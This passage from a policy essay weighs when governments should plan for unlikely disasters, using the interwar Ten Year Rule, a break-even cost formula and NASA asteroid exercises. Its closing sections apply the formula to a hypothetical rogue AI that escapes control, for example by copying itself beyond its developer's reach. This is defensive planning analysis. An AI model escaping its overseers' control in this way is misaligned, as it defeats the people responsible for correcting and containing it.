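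The assumption was correct for longer than its reputation suggests. Britain went to war in September 1939, so expecting ten years of peace was right until September 1929 and wrong only for the rule's last two and a half years. Churchill's version always assumed that war was at least ten years away. Under the 1919 version, the safe period would have shrunk each year and run out in August 1929, so ministers would have had to think about what came next.

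It is hard to say how much money the rule saved. *Interwar*, a chapter on the British and Commonwealth armies, puts total spending by the three services at £114.7 million in 1924/25 and £103 million in 1932/33. The Depression accounts for part of this fall of about a tenth. The Army's budget had fallen much further just after the war, from £974 million in 1918/19 to £45 million four years later, but any government would have made most of those cuts as the soldiers went home.

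The damage to the arms industry is easier to see. *Introductory* reports that Britain had at least four great armament firms in 1913 and only one by 1934. The Royal Arsenal at Woolwich employed 65,000 people in 1918 and fewer than 7,000 by 1933. The aircraft company Westland once tried to stay in business by making steel beer barrels. As late as 1937, the Army used wooden dummies in place of its heavier tanks on manoeuvres.

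The rule also made it hard to plan. In 1928 the officials responsible for military supplies asked what sort of war they should prepare for, including whether the country would be mountainous or flat, hot or cold, and whether it would have roads and railways. According to *Between the Wars*, a chapter of the official history of the war economy, the Committee of Imperial Defence could not tell them. It could only distinguish little wars from "great" ones, so nobody could work out how much steel or shipping a war would need.

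Some useful planning went on anyway. In 1929 the Treasury wrote a paper on prices in a great war. It covered rationing, taxes, and controls on wages and imports. These problems would be much the same whoever the enemy was.

Historians used to blame the Ten Year Rule for much of Britain's military weakness in the 1930s. *Treasury Control, the Ten Year Rule and British Service Policies, 1919-1924* (Ferris, 1987) showed that the rule had little effect on the services before 1924 and that the Treasury could not cut their budgets at will. *Winston Churchill and the Ten-Year Rule* (Bell, 2010) argues that even in the later 1920s its effect was more modest than most historians have recognised. *Interwar* supports both with figures showing that defence spending fell only from 2.9% of national output in 1927/28 to 2.7% at its low point in 1930/31.

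Events after 1932 also suggest that the rule mattered less than money. *Early Replacement, 1934-1938*, the next chapter of the official history of war production, explains that financial limits held back rearmament until the autumn of 1938, more than six years after the cabinet dropped the rule. Ministers would probably have made most of the same economies without it. The harm to planning was easier to avoid, because describing a likely war to the supply officials would have cost almost nothing. Churchill's wording applied only to budgets, and a government can work out how many tanks it would need without buying them.

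### A break-even formula

A simple formula can help a government decide which unlikely events to plan for. A plan is worth having if its average yearly benefit is greater than its yearly cost. The table shows the quantities in the formula, with invented numbers.

| Symbol | Meaning | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| C | Yearly cost of keeping the plan | $20 million |
| S | Yearly cost of signalling, such as alarm abroad if the plan leaks | $10 million |
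| T + R | Yearly value of the training (T) and of parts reused in other emergencies (R) | $5 million |
| L | Loss if the event happens | $100,000 million |
| t | Share of that loss the plan would avert | 1% |

If p is the probability that the event happens in a given year, the plan is worth p × t × L + T + R a year and costs C + S. It therefore pays if

p > (C + S − T − R) / (t × L)

With these numbers, the threshold is $25 million divided by $1,000 million, so the plan is worth its cost if the event's probability is above 2.5% a year, or about once in forty years. If the plan averts 5% of the loss instead of 1%, the threshold falls to 0.5%, or once in two hundred years.

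The signalling cost, S, is itself an average. A 5% chance each year of a leak that does $200 million of damage comes to $10 million a year. S could also be negative if publishing the plan reassured people or deterred an attack.

The colour plans had costs and benefits of all four kinds (C, S, T and R), but the evidence is too rough to quantify any of them.

If T + R is at least as large as C + S, the numerator is zero or less, and the plan is worth making however unlikely the event is. This is the military argument for planning for implausible wars. But a plan for a zombie attack could pass the same test, so the training and reuse should count only if the government could not have got them from a plan for something likelier. By that standard, War Plan Red lost most of its training value once the Army War College could practise against a German enemy instead.

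### Problems with the formula

The threshold depends heavily on t, which nobody can measure for an event that has never happened. A plan can also start well and then stop being useful. Gibbs finds in *Grand Strategy* that Britain's pre-war plans forecast the early months of the war in north-western Europe fairly accurately, but bore no relation to Germany's conquest of Western Europe or Japan's advance across South-east Asia. Judging the plans by the first winter would have greatly overstated their value. If a plan gives people false assurance, t may be negative, because they take risks they would otherwise have avoided.

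L causes the opposite problem, because anyone can make it bigger. Suppose an official values the loss of human civilisation at $1,000 trillion and keeps the other numbers the same. The plan is then worth its cost if the event has a one in 400,000 chance of happening each year, and nobody could show that the real chance is lower. The philosopher Nick Bostrom mocked this kind of reasoning in a dialogue, *Pascal's Mugging* (2009). A mugger who has forgotten his weapon persuades Pascal to hand over his wallet by promising him an enormous reward later. Pascal hardly believes him, but the mugger can always raise the reward until it outweighs the doubt.

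One reply is that t usually falls as L rises. A plan that averts 1% of the damage from a week-long disruption will not avert 1% of the damage from the end of civilisation, and if people can never regain control, a response plan averts nothing. Officials would do better to estimate t × L directly, because exaggerations would be much easier to notice. For example, they could estimate how many hospitals the plan would keep powered, or how many days sooner the banks would reopen.

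A harder problem is that many other scenarios would pass the same test. Ten plans at $20 million each would cost $200 million a year, which a large country could easily afford, but several of them would need the same engineers and duty officers. The formula compares each plan only with having no plan. To choose between plans, a government would have to compare how much each one saves per day of its experts' time.

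Rival scenarios can also call for opposite actions. If a hostile state attacked the power grid, the AI systems defending the grid might need to stay on, so a plan to shut AI down quickly could make that emergency worse.

### Planning for capabilities and for a few cases

A government can avoid writing a plan for every danger by starting with what responders need to be able to do. The Pentagon adopted this approach, called capability-based planning, in its 2001 defence review. Planners were to think more about how an enemy might fight than about who the enemy might be or where the war would happen. For AI, the capabilities might include isolating a data centre, running hospitals without the internet, and checking whether computer logs are genuine.

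This approach reduces competition between scenarios, because the same capability can serve several of them. It also makes p less important, since a government doesn't need to know how likely each danger is if it is fairly sure that at least one will occur. CNAS similarly recommends that the American government build three general capacities: noticing new AI risks, changing policy quickly and responding to incidents. But it also recommends contingency plans for particular AI scenarios, so that officials can act faster.

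The British supply officials of 1928 show why general capacities are not enough. The Committee of Imperial Defence eventually defined a great war as one that would use all the nation's resources. The definition was sensible, but it didn't help anyone decide how many lorries to order. Planners need a particular case to work out quantities, even if the case is partly invented.

Planners can choose a few representative cases that make different demands, and hope that the real emergency will resemble one of them or fall between them. The five Rainbow plans worked roughly like this. In the 2000s, American homeland security officials used a list of fifteen scenarios, including a nuclear explosion, an influenza pandemic, a major earthquake and a cyberattack. Each scenario on such a list had to test something the others left out, even if it was not the most likely of its kind.

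The main danger is treating an example as a forecast, as British officials did with pandemic influenza before Covid-19. Using several cases makes this mistake less likely. It also makes an inflated L easier to spot, because planners have to specify where the damage happens and how people are hurt in each case.

### Asteroid exercises

An asteroid impact is another very unlikely event that could do enormous damage and that most people know from films. NASA and FEMA have held joint tabletop exercises about one since 2013. Each uses a different kind of scenario, so the series is a good example of planning for representative cases. In the first, described in NASA's *Tabletop Exercise for Short Warning Near Earth Object Impact Event* (2013), astronomers found an asteroid up to 100 metres across about a month before it might hit. In 2022, according to SpaceNews, the players had six months before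 a small asteroid struck North Carolina. In 2024 they had 14 years. Officials can do little with a month's warning except move people out of the way, but with 14 years they may be able to push the asteroid off course.

In the 2024 scenario, the asteroid had a 72% chance of hitting Earth. NASA's *5th Interagency Planetary Defense Tabletop Exercise* (2024) estimates that an impact would affect about 270,000 people on average, with a range from zero to 20 million. Multiplying the average by 72% gives roughly 200,000 people, which is p × L with L measured in people instead of dollars.

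Astronomers can make such calculations for real asteroids too. In December 2024, they discovered one called 2024 YR4. A month later, its chance of hitting Earth in 2032 passed 1%, the level at which the International Asteroid Warning Network issues a notification, according to IAWN's *2024 YR4* (2026). The probability rose to 2.3%, then peaked at 3.1%, according to The Asteroid News' *JWST Observations Rule Out Lunar Impact by 2024 YR4*. By late February 2025, it had fallen far below 1%. A 4.3% chance of hitting the Moon remained for another year, until the James Webb Space Telescope ruled out an impact there.

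The odds changed because astronomers learned more about the asteroid's path, not because the path itself changed. At first, they knew only that the asteroid would pass somewhere along a very long stretch of space that included Earth. As they narrowed that stretch, Earth took up a larger share of it, so the probability of impact rose. When they narrowed it further, Earth was outside it. A government that had started building a spacecraft when the odds reached 3.1% would have wasted its money, because a few more weeks of inexpensive observation settled the question.

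Despite the good odds, no specific disaster management plan for an asteroid impact exists, according to NASA's *Planetary Defense Interagency Tabletop Exercise 5 After-Action Report* (2024). Participants in the exercise suggested starting from plans for more common disasters. They also found that nobody had settled how governments would decide to launch a mission. The value of t is uncertain here too, because engineers have tried only one method of deflecting an asteroid in space, hitting it with a spacecraft, and only once.

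Many players wanted more information about the imaginary asteroid as soon as possible, but doubted that anyone would pay for it until the danger was clearer. Officials who want to study rogue AI could easily face the same problem. Astronomers can calculate precise odds only for known asteroids. SpacePolicyOnline's *Tabletop Exercise Illuminates Gaps in Responding to Theoretical Asteroid Threats* (2024) reports that Lindley Johnson, who used to run NASA's planetary defence work, said the "largest gap" was not knowing the whole population of asteroids.

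The exercises have led to some practical improvements. The 2022 exercise identified 11 gaps, which NASA reviewed two years later. By then, NASA had trained more people to run its computer models of impact damage, for example, but still lacked good enough radar for planetary defence.

### Where a rogue AI fits

No instrument can measure the odds of a rogue AI, but Chorev and Predd (2025) of RAND argue in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* that governments should prepare anyway. They observe that leaders rarely get to choose which crises they face, citing the September 11 attacks, the Arab revolutions of 2011 and Russia's invasion of Ukraine. In each case, they say, policymakers could foresee many of the underlying forces but mostly failed to plan for the hardest consequences. They want leaders to be ready to change their plans for AI, whether those leaders expect a lot from the technology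 or very little.

These examples are all surprises that happened. To know whether planning for them would have been worthwhile, we would also have to count the equally alarming possibilities that never happened, and there must have been many. Chorev and Predd make a good case against a Ten Year Rule for AI, but they don't show that a rogue AI deserves a plan more than other dangers do.

A sceptic and a worried official can at least use the formula to see which disagreements would change the decision. Suppose the sceptic is 90% sure that no AI system could ever escape control, but thinks that if escape is possible, it has a 10% chance of happening each year. Her overall estimate is then 1% a year. With the invented costs above, a plan would be worth its cost if it averted 5% of the loss but not if it averted 1%. Suppose the official accepts the 10% figure but thinks there is a 50% chance that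 escape is possible. His estimate is then 5% a year, and he would want the plan in both cases. If the plan averted only 0.1% of the loss, the chance of escape would have to exceed 25% a year to justify it, so neither should want it.

Planners could argue for years about whether AI is dangerous, but the decision depends just as much on the plan's chances of working. They can partly test whether it would work, for example by checking that a hospital's backup system starts. Such tests would not show how a rogue AI would behave, but they would expose some of the ways the plan is bound to fail.

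It also helps to separate incidents by severity, because a plan may be useful only at some levels. The numbers in this table are again invented, and the yearly cost after subtracting training and reuse value is still $25 million.

| Incident | L ($ million) | t | Yearly probability at which the plan pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| People regain control within days | 1,000 | 20% | 12.5% |
| People regain control at very high cost | 100,000 | 1% | 2.5% |
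| People never regain control | Any amount | 0% | None |

A single plan could cover the first two kinds of incident, so a government can add their benefits together. If the milder kind had a 5% chance each year and the more serious kind a 1.5% chance, the plan would break even, although neither would justify it alone. The break-in at Hugging Face makes the milder kind more plausible, though it seems to have cost far less than a billion dollars. For the worst kind, a government would have to spend on prevention.

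For example, most preparations for a large cyberattack by a hostile state would also help against a rogue AI. But a rogue AI has no government that diplomats could threaten or bargain with, and responders might not be able to trust their own AI tools. A planner could add these complications to an existing cyberattack plan instead of writing a separate one. If this reduced C to $4 million, S to $5 million and T + R to $1 million, the threshold at t = 1% would fall from 2.5% to 0.8% a year.

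A government that decides against any plan is making an assumption about the future, as the War Cabinet did in 1919. It should write the assumption down, with an expiry date and a list of events that would end it sooner, such as an AI system copying itself to computers its developer can't reach. A promise to review the assumption is weaker than an expiry date. The Ten Year Rule was supposed to be reviewed every year, but when Prime Minister Ramsay MacDonald wanted to abandon it in 1931, his foreign secretary persuaded the government to keep it.
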